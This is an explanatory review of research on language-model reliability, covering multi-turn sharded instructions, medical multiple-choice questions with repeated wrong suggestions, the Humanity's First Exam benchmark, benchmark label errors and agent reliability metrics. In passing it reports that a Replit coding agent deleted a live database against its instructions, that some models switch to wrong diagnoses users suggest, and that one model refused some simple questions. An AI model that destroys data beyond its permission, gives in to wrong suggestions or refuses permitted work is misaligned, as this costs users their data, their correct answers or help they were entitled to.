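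The study doesn't break down complaints by model, plan or effort setting, so it can't show how many of the bad answers a better configuration would have prevented. Its broad category also doesn't distinguish an assistant that always makes the same mistake from one that makes it occasionally. Lawyers' answers show that unreliability and usefulness can go together. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, yet as a group they also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions.

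## Reliability in conversations: the same task given at once or piece by piece

People often begin a chat with an assistant by giving an underspecified instruction, one that leaves out details the model needs, and add the details later. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and others in which people who had to convey complete instructions through a chat window included every detail only 34% of the time. Most benchmarks put everything in the first message, so they can't measure how much this habit hurts performance. Laban and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research and Salesforce Research, measured this by giving models the same tasks all at once and piece by piece.

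### The experiment

One of the tasks is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues split this problem into five pieces, or shards, to make a sharded instruction. In the first shard, the user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. In every sharded instruction, the first shard states the overall goal and the rest make sense in any order. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand.

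Each task came in three settings. In Full, the model got the original wording in one message. In Sharded, a simulated user revealed the shards one at a time. In Concat (short for "concatenated"), the model got all the shards at once as a bulleted list. Concat was a control, since models would have done badly there too if the splitting and rewording had lost information.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, played the user. It had all the shards and picked whichever best fitted the conversation, for instance one that answered a question the model under test had just asked. It was instructed to play a lazy user in a hurry, and never to reveal more than one shard per message or repeat one. Nobody told the model under test that more details were coming.

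A conversation ended when the model got the answer right or the user ran out of shards, and its score was that of the model's best attempt. This scoring favours Sharded, which allows up to five tries at the snowball problem, while Full allows only one. Laban and colleagues also checked a sample of the conversations for mistakes by the simulated user or the automatic marking. They found mistakes in fewer than 5% of them, and mistakes that disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

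The full experiment used 600 instructions of six kinds: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software ("actions"), school maths, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Fifteen models from eight developers attempted each instruction ten times in each setting, at temperature 1, though two of the models couldn't take in enough text for the summaries. That came to more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

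### How much worse the models did

Scores were lower in Sharded than in Full for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. These are the averages over all the models, calculated from the scores that Laban and colleagues published:

| Task | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Actions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
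| Maths | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

On average, a model kept 61% of its Full score in Sharded, the 39% drop the paper is known for. In Concat it kept 95.1%, partly because the researchers had removed any instruction whose Concat score fell below 80% of its Full score in trial runs. That filtering made Concat a useful control, because the remaining instructions carried the same information in both forms. The loss in Sharded therefore has to come from how the information arrived.

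The paper's introduction also gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points. The 39% is instead relative to each model's starting score. As a relative fall, 90 to 65 is only 28%, so the figures still don't quite match, and Laban and colleagues don't show which scores they averaged to get 90 and 65. Across all models and tasks, the average falls from about 67 to about 40, which is 27 points, or 40%.

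Stronger models kept about the same share of their Full score as weaker ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with much lower scores, kept 62.5%. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better, at 64.1% and 60.8%. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, and the researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions that can lead the model into errors later.

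Most of the loss came from bad runs getting worse. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability (U) rose by 112%. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the 90th percentile score fell from 82 to 71, while the 10th percentile score fell from 68 to 24. Across the models, good and bad runs of the same Sharded instruction differed by about 50 points.

Stronger models were also more reliable in the Full setting, where unreliability (U) was 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the Sharded setting, U was 50 for Gemini and 56 for Llama. A buyer who compared these models on complete instructions would see a large difference in reliability that mostly disappears in conversation.

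Aptitude is a crude measure on pass-or-fail tasks, so its small fall is not very reassuring. It stays at 100 even if a model's success rate on an instruction drops from 95% to 20%. The figures therefore show only that models still succeeded on some runs, possibly few. This matters in practice because it means the models had not lost the ability to do these tasks altogether, so trying again after a failure could work.

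### How realistic the conversations are

Few people would take five messages to ask about the snowballs, so one could object that the splitting is artificial. To test this, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each and regrouped the content into two to seven larger pieces. GPT-4o had a U of 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two messages and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 32, 45 and 56.

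The researchers conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are two. GPT-4o's results don't fit this very well, since its unreliability (U) kept rising with more pieces. But splitting the task into just two messages did more than half the damage, so the effect doesn't depend on a user who reveals unrealistically little at a time. The researchers warn that these instructions were more complicated than most in the experiment, which averaged three to five pieces. Splitting a simpler request in two might do less damage.

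The simulated user is harder to defend, because it gives a model less help than real users do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that people in real conversations reveal 56% of what they want in the first message, and that a third of their messages only repeat things they have already said. The user in the snowball conversation starts with one shard out of five and may never repeat itself.

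In other ways, the simulation is easier for models than real conversations are. The simulated user always supplies every detail by the end, and never misunderstands a term, changes the goal or gives up in frustration. Laban and colleagues argue that for these reasons the experiment most likely underestimates how often models get lost in real use.

Later work gives them some support. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which Laban co-wrote, reran some of the same instructions with a simulator trained to imitate users. This simulator's wording varied more from run to run than that of GPT-4o in the same role, and the assistant's scores were lower. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users are more easily satisfied than real ones and give far more positive feedback, and warns that tests based on them may overestimate chatbots.

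*UserSWE* (2026) compared two kinds of simulated user for coding agents. One was clear and correct in every message, while the other's clarity and accuracy changed over the conversation, as they do in recorded sessions. Users were clear and correct at the start of only 19% of 13,530 recorded sessions. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.656 with the ideal user and 0.580 with the more realistic one. Two of the other three agents also did better with the ideal user, but Kimi-K3 did worse.

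The 39% drop may be too high or too low an estimate for everyday use, because real users say more at the start but also make more mistakes. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test. It is good evidence that giving a model information piece by piece can seriously harm its performance, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is for a typical user.

They also acknowledge that they tested only analytical tasks, in English and in text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the results extend to creative work. Someone who develops a short story with a model over twenty messages may have no fixed answer in mind, and a first draft that misses some of the requirements might even be useful.

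### What goes wrong

Laban and colleagues propose four causes based on the recorded conversations. The clearest is that models answer too soon. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 31 points when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers the snowball problem before the user mentions melting in the last shard will get three hours. It then has to abandon that answer, but models often fail to do so.

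This leads to the next cause, which is that models rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. In one conversation, a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Before the user had given any details, the model made up four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and estimated the calories in each. When the user then mentioned 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model added them to its list as types E and F and kept revising its figures for the made-up pastries. Its final answer was 45,000 calories, which covers only the muffins, instead of the correct total of 85,000.

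Answers also get longer as the conversation goes on. The last attempts in Sharded conversations tended to be 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same tasks given in a single message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, which suggests that they still contained code left over from earlier guesses.

Models also make less use of what the user said in the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user adds new documents with each message. In summaries written after the eighth message, 20% of citations pointed to documents from that message and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third.

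The remaining cause is wordiness. Laban and colleagues ranked the ten runs of each instruction by the length of the model's replies. The two runs with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 points, and the two with the longest averaged 35.6. The pattern held for five of the six tasks, but this five-point difference can explain only a small part of the 27-point fall.

Most of this evidence is correlational. The instructions that tempt a model into answering early may simply be the harder ones, for example. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a more direct test of the reliance on earlier attempts. It used sharded maths problems again, but deleted the model's own past replies from the conversation and left only the user's messages. Scores partly recovered. The earlier replies were therefore doing some of the harm, though not all of it. (Another explanation, in *Intent Mismatch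 Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), is a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean.)

Spreading a task over several messages isn't harmful in itself. Laban and colleagues showed this with a seventh task, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence German documents into English. In Sharded, the user supplied two sentences at a time, and neither model did worse than when it got the whole document at once. GPT-4o scored 40.9 in Sharded and 35.9 with the whole document, while GPT-4o-mini scored 42.1 in Sharded and 41.7 with the whole document.

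A model can translate two sentences at a time because later sentences rarely change how the earlier ones should be translated. In the snowball problem, the melting changes the whole answer. The researchers therefore expect models to get lost when they have to produce something new, the request has at least three parts, and each part affects the entire solution. This guess is reasonable, but it is based on a single exception. The translation score also measures overlap with a reference translation, so it could miss faults that only show across a whole document, such as a name translated in two different ways.

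### Lower temperature and reminders

Lowering the temperature reduces randomness, so it might narrow the gap between good and bad runs. Laban and colleagues tested this on 40 instructions with 20 runs each. It worked well in Full, where GPT-4o's U fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0.

In Sharded, GPT-4o's U was 41.0 when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature 1. With both at 0, it was still 29.7, about twice the limit of 15 that is one of the researchers' three criteria for a reliable model. For GPT-4o-mini, lowering only the model's temperature didn't reduce U, which went from 49.8 to 51.0.

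Runs still differ slightly at temperature zero, as the Feynman test showed. In a conversation, a different word in the model's first reply can change which detail the user gives next, and the model then builds on both that reply and that detail.

An app could also automatically remind the model of what the user has said. Laban and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on the four pass-or-fail tasks. In Snowball, every message repeats all the details so far and adds a new one. In Recap, the conversation runs as usual, and then one last message tells the model that its answers were wrong, lists all the details again and asks for another try.

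| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

Snowball recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. Recap recovered about half, but an app couldn't easily use it because the app would have to detect when the user had finished.

Recap is more interesting as evidence about the cause. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the list of details in a fresh conversation, but 76.6 when given such a list at the end of an unsuccessful one. Having all the information in one place wasn't enough to restore the higher score while the old attempts were still in the conversation. This agrees with the experiment in which past replies were deleted.

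Warning the model helped even less. The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with a gain of nearly seven points on Python and a loss of six on actions.

They advise users to start again when a conversation goes wrong. The user can first ask the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then paste that message into a new chat. This turns a Sharded conversation into something close to Concat. It works only for people who notice that the answer is wrong, and they have to do a job that the assistant should have done.

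### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all 15 models. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, chose the paper as one of its two Outstanding Papers for 2026. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) say that the award committee discussed concerns about "dated models" but considered the conclusions and method still relevant to the latest ones. They praised the experimental design and pointed out that models learn largely from plain text and single exchanges, although people mostly use them in conversations.

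Laban's team had by then repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new drop as the difference between Concat and Sharded, while the 39% compares Full with Sharded. Measured from Concat, the original drop would have been about 36%.

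The biggest gains were on Python, where some of the newer models lost only 10 to 20%. The average model in the original experiment lost about 30% there, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 16%.

Microsoft hosts the code for the experiment in a repository described on its page *Lost in Conversation* (2026), so other groups can run the test. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) compared five models and found that all of them did worse in Sharded, where the task is given piece by piece. OpenAI's Luna lost the least of the five, 13.7 points, and a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba lost the most, 22.4. GPT-4o, an older model than Luna, lost 19.3 in the same test. The models that did best with complete instructions didn't always lose the least.

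The loss seems to be smaller for factual questions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions and found a relative drop of 17% when the models answered from memory. Letting them search for documents improved the answers but didn't remove the drop. The smaller loss roughly fits Laban and colleagues' guess about which tasks are vulnerable, since short factual answers leave less to revise than a program does.

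Laban expected users who change their minds to cause steeper losses, according to The Decoder. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found relative drops of up to about 30% with such users. That is no steeper than the 33% drop in the retest, but the tasks were different, so the two figures are hard to compare. On software problems, some agents, such as GPT-5.1, easily used up their allowance of 100 tool calls when the user's goal shifted.

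Extra training can make models better at tasks given piece by piece. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in Sharded conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### Medical questions with one suggestion at a time

A conversation can also go wrong when the model has all the facts from the start. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions from the US medical licensing exam, Indian medical entrance exams and difficult cases published in journals of the American Medical Association.

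The model sees the complete question in the first message, with two of the possible answers, one right and one wrong. Each later message offers another wrong answer and asks the model to keep its current answer or switch. This imitates a patient or doctor who keeps suggesting other diagnoses. Guo and colleagues compared the results with those from giving the model all the options at once.

In this study, a single wrong switch ends the conversation and counts as a failure, which is much harsher than the marking in Laban and colleagues' experiment, where a model gets credit for its best attempt. A model with a 95% chance of choosing correctly at each step would get through four steps only 81% of the time. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The study reports averages over many questions, so it doesn't show how much repeated runs of the same question differ.

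On the licensing questions, accuracy fell by 16.4 points on average, from 57.4% to 41.0%. Three models account for more than half of that fall, and without them the average is about 7.5 points. Qwen 3 32B went from 70.2% to 5.9%, and the 8B and 14B versions ended at almost the same score. A model that chose at random between the old answer and the new one at each of four steps would score 6.25%, so these three seem to have been choosing more or less at random. That could be a problem with the format of the test as much as a tendency to accept suggestions.

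GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost only 1 to 3 points on each of the three sets of questions, while GPT-4o lost 5 to 17.

GPT-5.2 did much worse when none of the suggested diagnoses was right. Guo and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "none of the above", so the model had to keep rejecting every diagnosis. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer or waiting for more information instead of guessing. GPT-5.2 kept rejecting them to the end on 69.5% of the licensing questions and on just under half of the questions in the other two sets. When it had started with a correct diagnosis, it had kept it on between 76% and 90% of questions.

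Guo and colleagues report abstention losses of 21 to 35 points compared with a single message. Those losses are doubtful because their single-message scores for abstention are identical to those for ordinary accuracy, for all 17 models and all three sets of questions, which would be very unlikely if they had measured the two separately. The comparison between the two kinds of conversation doesn't depend on those scores, and it still shows that GPT-5.2 was considerably worse at maintaining that no option was right than at defending a correct answer.

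The researchers also tested whether models would switch to the right answer when it was suggested later, since a model that never changed its answer would not be useful either. After correctly rejecting one wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.2 accepted the right one about 90% of the time. It accepted another wrong one 4% of the time on the licensing questions and about 20% of the time on the others. On the journal cases, GPT-4o accepted the right diagnosis 94% of the time but also accepted a wrong one 53% of the time, so a doctor would learn little from its agreement with a suggested diagnosis.

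Guo and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on human ratings, which can teach a model to agree with whatever the user proposes. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation. Comparing the same model before and after such training would help, as would presenting the new options as coming from a textbook instead of the user.

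## Getting simple questions right every time

A short question that contains everything a model needs gives it far fewer chances to go wrong than a long conversation does, and the best models now answer most such questions correctly. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that tests whether models get these questions right every time. Kelly and colleagues designed it to measure models' reliability floor, the share of simple tasks that a model gets right on every repeat and every close variant. Most benchmarks for leading models instead measure the ceiling, the hardest tasks a model can do.

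### How the researchers chose the questions

The exam has 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants that need the same skill. In one image prompt, the question is "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" and the answer is four. For the seed question in another family, the model must give the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture. The variants use other pictures and cover the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants.

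Kelly and colleagues began with seed questions, drawn from simple chatbot mistakes that people had shared on social media, and wrote variants that tested the same skills. Each seed had to test a single skill, require no expertise, and be so easy that a leading model's failure would look absurd. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, answered each seed four times, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. At least one model from a panel of seven also had to get each variant wrong.

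Four people then tried each seed using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its seed, which left 251 families. A check for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and grading problems removed another 115. People answered the remaining seeds correctly 90.8% of the time, so "simple" here doesn't mean that people never make mistakes. The best twelve models all scored slightly above 90.8% on a single attempt at the full set of prompts.

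### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

Family pass@4 and family pass^4 extend pass@k and pass^k to a whole family. With four runs of each of the four prompts, family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 runs is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all of them are.

The researchers ran each prompt six times and estimated both figures from the results. Suppose a model gets three prompts in a family right on all six runs and the fourth on five. There are 15 ways to choose four runs out of six, and only five of them exclude the run with the mistake, so the fourth prompt scores one third. The family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, so it is also one third. A second mistake on the same prompt would cut the family's score to one fifteenth, and a third would cut it to zero.

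Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and scored 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. The gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google.

Requiring 16 correct answers magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Some of its shortfall came from refusals on 1.6% of runs. Counting those as correct would have raised its family pass^4 by about four points.

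### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Random mistakes alone could produce a low score on family pass^4. If every run independently had the same chance p of being right, family pass^4 would be p¹⁶. For GPT-6.2 Astra, p is 0.978, so family pass^4 would be about 0.70. The table compares this calculation with the actual scores for nine of the 18 models.

| Model | Single attempt | Family pass^4 if errors were independent | Actual family pass^4 |
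|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | under 1% | 18.6% |

All nine models did far better than the calculation predicts, so their errors are concentrated on relatively few questions. Each model gets most questions right every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly over the questions, it would have to get 99.5% of single attempts right to reach its actual score.

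The errors could cluster on whole families, which would suggest that a model lacks a skill, or on single prompts. To distinguish the two, Kelly and colleagues raised each model's pass^4 on single prompts to the fourth power. This allows for repeated failure on the same prompt but treats the four prompts in a family as independent. The result for Gemini 4 Carbon is 77.4%. So most of the gap between the 49% in the table and the actual 80.5% comes from failing the same prompt repeatedly, and only about three points come from failing several prompts in one family.

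This makes the failures hard to predict. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four prompts. Someone who sees a model read the colours off one sign correctly six times can't be sure that it will read the next one correctly.

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varies from run to run. It has a 97.9% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four runs and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. It gets about eleven of the 544 prompts, the remaining 2.1%, wrong nearly every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's figures are 83.6% and 52.6%, so it gets many prompts right in some runs and wrong in others.

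Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail simple tasks for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. But family pass@4 is a very generous test of ability. One right answer to any of the four prompts is enough, so GPT-6.2 Astra gets 100% even though it almost never solves about eleven of the prompts. Run-to-run variation causes about half of the shortfall on average, but very little of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Making that model more consistent would hardly raise its score unless it also learned to solve those prompts.

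### Images and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Many wrong answers were close, such as a count that was off by one. These labels come from Claude Fable 5.2, which judged one failed answer per model for each prompt and was also one of the models under test. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share of perception errors at 72%.

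People and models found different types of question hard. On all 315 candidate seeds, including those the researchers later dropped, people scored highest on the vision questions, at 84%, and lowest on those about maths and following rules, at 76%. On the final seeds, the models averaged lowest on vision, at 83%, and highest on maths and rules, at 98%. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order is comparable. But people who judge how hard a question is for a model by how hard they find it will often be wrong.

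More reasoning helps much more with text and symbols than with vision. Kelly and colleagues ran all 18 models at low effort and again at a high setting, usually the highest on offer. Averaging their results gives these figures for family pass^4:

| Kind of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and following rules | 57% | 81% |
| Vision | 50% | 54% |

The gain was 28.5 points on questions that set strict rules for the answer, such as a required format, and 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. A model that works through a text problem step by step can catch a mistake, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts. This may explain the difference, although the experiment doesn't test it directly.

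A little reasoning can raise scores a lot. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. Some models gained nothing from the highest setting. Gemini 4 Neon wrote about twelve times as much reasoning at that setting as at low effort, and its score went from 86.8% to 85.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The effort setting can therefore change which model looks most reliable. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra falls from 92.4% to 74.3%, behind both Gemini 4 Neon and the older GPT-6 Astra. "Low" doesn't mean the same amount of reasoning for each company's models, so this comparison doesn't control for how much each model reasons. Still, someone using GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort shouldn't expect the reliability in the headline result.

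### What the scores can't estimate

A family pass^4 of 92.4% doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra fails 7.6% of everyday questions, because the exam consists of questions that models are unusually likely to fail. The researchers kept seeds and variants only if a model in the test panel had failed them. When they cut families from five prompts to four, they usually removed a faulty variant if there was one, and otherwise one that models found easy. They don't report how many easy questions they rejected for each question they kept, so nobody can work out from the score how often a model fails on ordinary requests.

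The selection is less of a problem for comparing models. Sixteen of the 18 came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so they weren't on the screening panel. Their results could still depend on which weaknesses they share with the older models that were.

The questions are also narrow. Each is a single message with a short answer that a program can mark, and the models had no search or other tools. Many of the images came from Google's Gemini models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. This could favour Google's models, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall and on the questions with images.

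The human comparison is also incomplete, because people saw only the seeds and answered each one once, so their family pass^4 is unknown. A person who is right 90.8% of the time might well make at least one mistake in 16 attempts.

Google has released 112 of the prompts and is keeping the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on them. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also holding a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that leading models fail. The contest could make the questions more varied, but contestants will again be looking for failures.

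### Faulty questions and genuine mistakes

When a model gets a simple question wrong, the question or its answer key may be at fault. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in 15 older benchmarks. Leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and many researchers blamed the remaining errors on the benchmark and moved on to harder tests. Vendrow and colleagues argued that this habit gave developers no reason to fix the models' remaining mistakes.

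Researchers gave questions from each benchmark to several leading models and inspected by hand every question where any model's answer didn't match the answer key. They corrected wrong keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. One problem mentioned 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer in its key was two. Another began with ten stalls of cows and referred to "the twenty stalls" a sentence later.

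The researchers who blamed the benchmarks were partly right. Faults in the questions or answer keys caused more than half of the apparent errors on eight of the 14 benchmarks for which Vendrow and colleagues could make the comparison. Cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, another set of school maths problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K. But on the Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to, the average fell only from 16.6 to 15.0.

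The remaining errors were the models' own. No model got every question right on the cleaned version of GSM8K, although only 274 questions were left. According to the paper's introduction, no leading model achieved a perfect score on most of the tasks. The detailed results don't support this, since OpenAI's o1 made no mistakes on ten of the 15 benchmarks.

Clean labels also made it easier to find patterns in the mistakes. One problem asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 pupils. The division gives exactly 737, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded it up to 738, explaining that there can't be a fraction of a bus. Vendrow and colleagues wrote more problems of this kind and found that the model made the same mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. The model still got most of those questions right, so errors can cluster on certain questions and still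 vary from one attempt to the next.

Their method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) later reported more invalid questions in GSM8K and in another maths benchmark they had cleaned. Grading can also go wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts judge whether each apparent error was the fault of the model, the benchmark or the grader. Most grader errors came from programs that rejected correct answers written in an equivalent mathematical form.

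Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions from existing sets and didn't select questions because models failed them. Their error counts therefore give a fairer picture of how early 2025 models did on ordinary exercises than Humanity's First Exam gives for current models. But they didn't require a model to succeed on repeated runs and close variants, so they could have missed questions that a model gets right only some of the time.

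Faulty questions matter more when a test requires perfection. In Humanity's First Exam, one wrong answer key would make a model that always answers correctly fail a whole family and lose 0.7 points. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, and it flagged only 3% of wrong answers as possibly correct or defensible. Some prompts still look suspicious. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The researchers had checked that family by hand and found its answers unambiguous. The variant may contain a detail that models consistently misread, but a result like that is a good reason to check the answer key again.

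## Reliability of agents: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A chatbot that miscounts the mugs in a picture only gives a wrong answer, but an agent can issue a refund, cancel a booking or delete a file, so its mistakes can cost money or destroy data before anyone notices. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

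A company can know how often its agent succeeds over many runs without knowing how bad the failures are, whether the agent gives any warning of them, or whether it would keep working if a supplier changed a date format. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They found that these four concerns recur in the standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and other fields where a failure can kill people.

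### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Consistency means an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. If an airline's agent approves a refund request in three runs and denies the identical request in two, customers with the same claim will get different treatment. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for computers in reactors.

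Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The FAA requires manufacturers to test aircraft sensors in turbulence and at extreme temperatures. For an agent, comparable changes might be a tool timing out, a database listing its fields in a different order, or a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

An agent is predictable if its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and nothing in its answer suggested that it might be wrong. The customer relied on the answer and bought a full-fare ticket. The airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each.

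Safety here means only that the harm stays limited when the agent fails. Two file-management agents might each succeed on 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder while the other occasionally deletes one permanently. Aviation rules base the acceptable failure rate on how severe the consequences are, and the FAA's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours.

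Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using engineering terms for agents does not provide the guarantees those terms have in engineering. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For agents, there is no agreement on what counts as a failure or on which requests and tools they should be able to handle. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningless without a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They warn that the evidence may no longer apply whenever the model or its tools change, and they add recoverability and governability as further dimensions of reliability.

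### The twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues turn the four dimensions into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

Four metrics cover consistency. Outcome consistency is highest when an agent passes a task every time or fails it every time. Two others compare the agent's actions between runs, the first by their mix and the second by their order. Suppose one run of a coding task goes search, read, edit, test, and another goes search, edit, read, test. The pair scores 1 on the first metric because the mix of actions is identical, and 0.5 on the second because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in four steps. The fourth metric, resource consistency, falls as cost, time and the number of tool calls vary more between runs.

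The three robustness metrics are ratios. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and on 72% after someone rewords the requests, its robustness to rewording is 0.9. The other two metrics are the same ratio for tool faults and for changes in the format of data and tools. Any ratio above 1 counts as 1.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration measures how closely that confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help anyone decide which results to check because they are all the same.

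The third predictability metric, the Brier score, reflects both properties. If c is the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

1 − average of (c − y)²

The agent that always reports 70% gets 0.79. If it instead reported 95% for every success and 30% for every failure, it would get 0.97.

Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent follows every rule on a list, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. Harm severity is calculated only from the runs with violations. Each one gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and the score is 1 minus the average weight.

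The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and treat it as a separate hard constraint because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of runs and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% has a combined safety score of 0.99, which would raise its overall score if safety were included. Because the safety score is also an average, a buyer would need to see the individual violations too.

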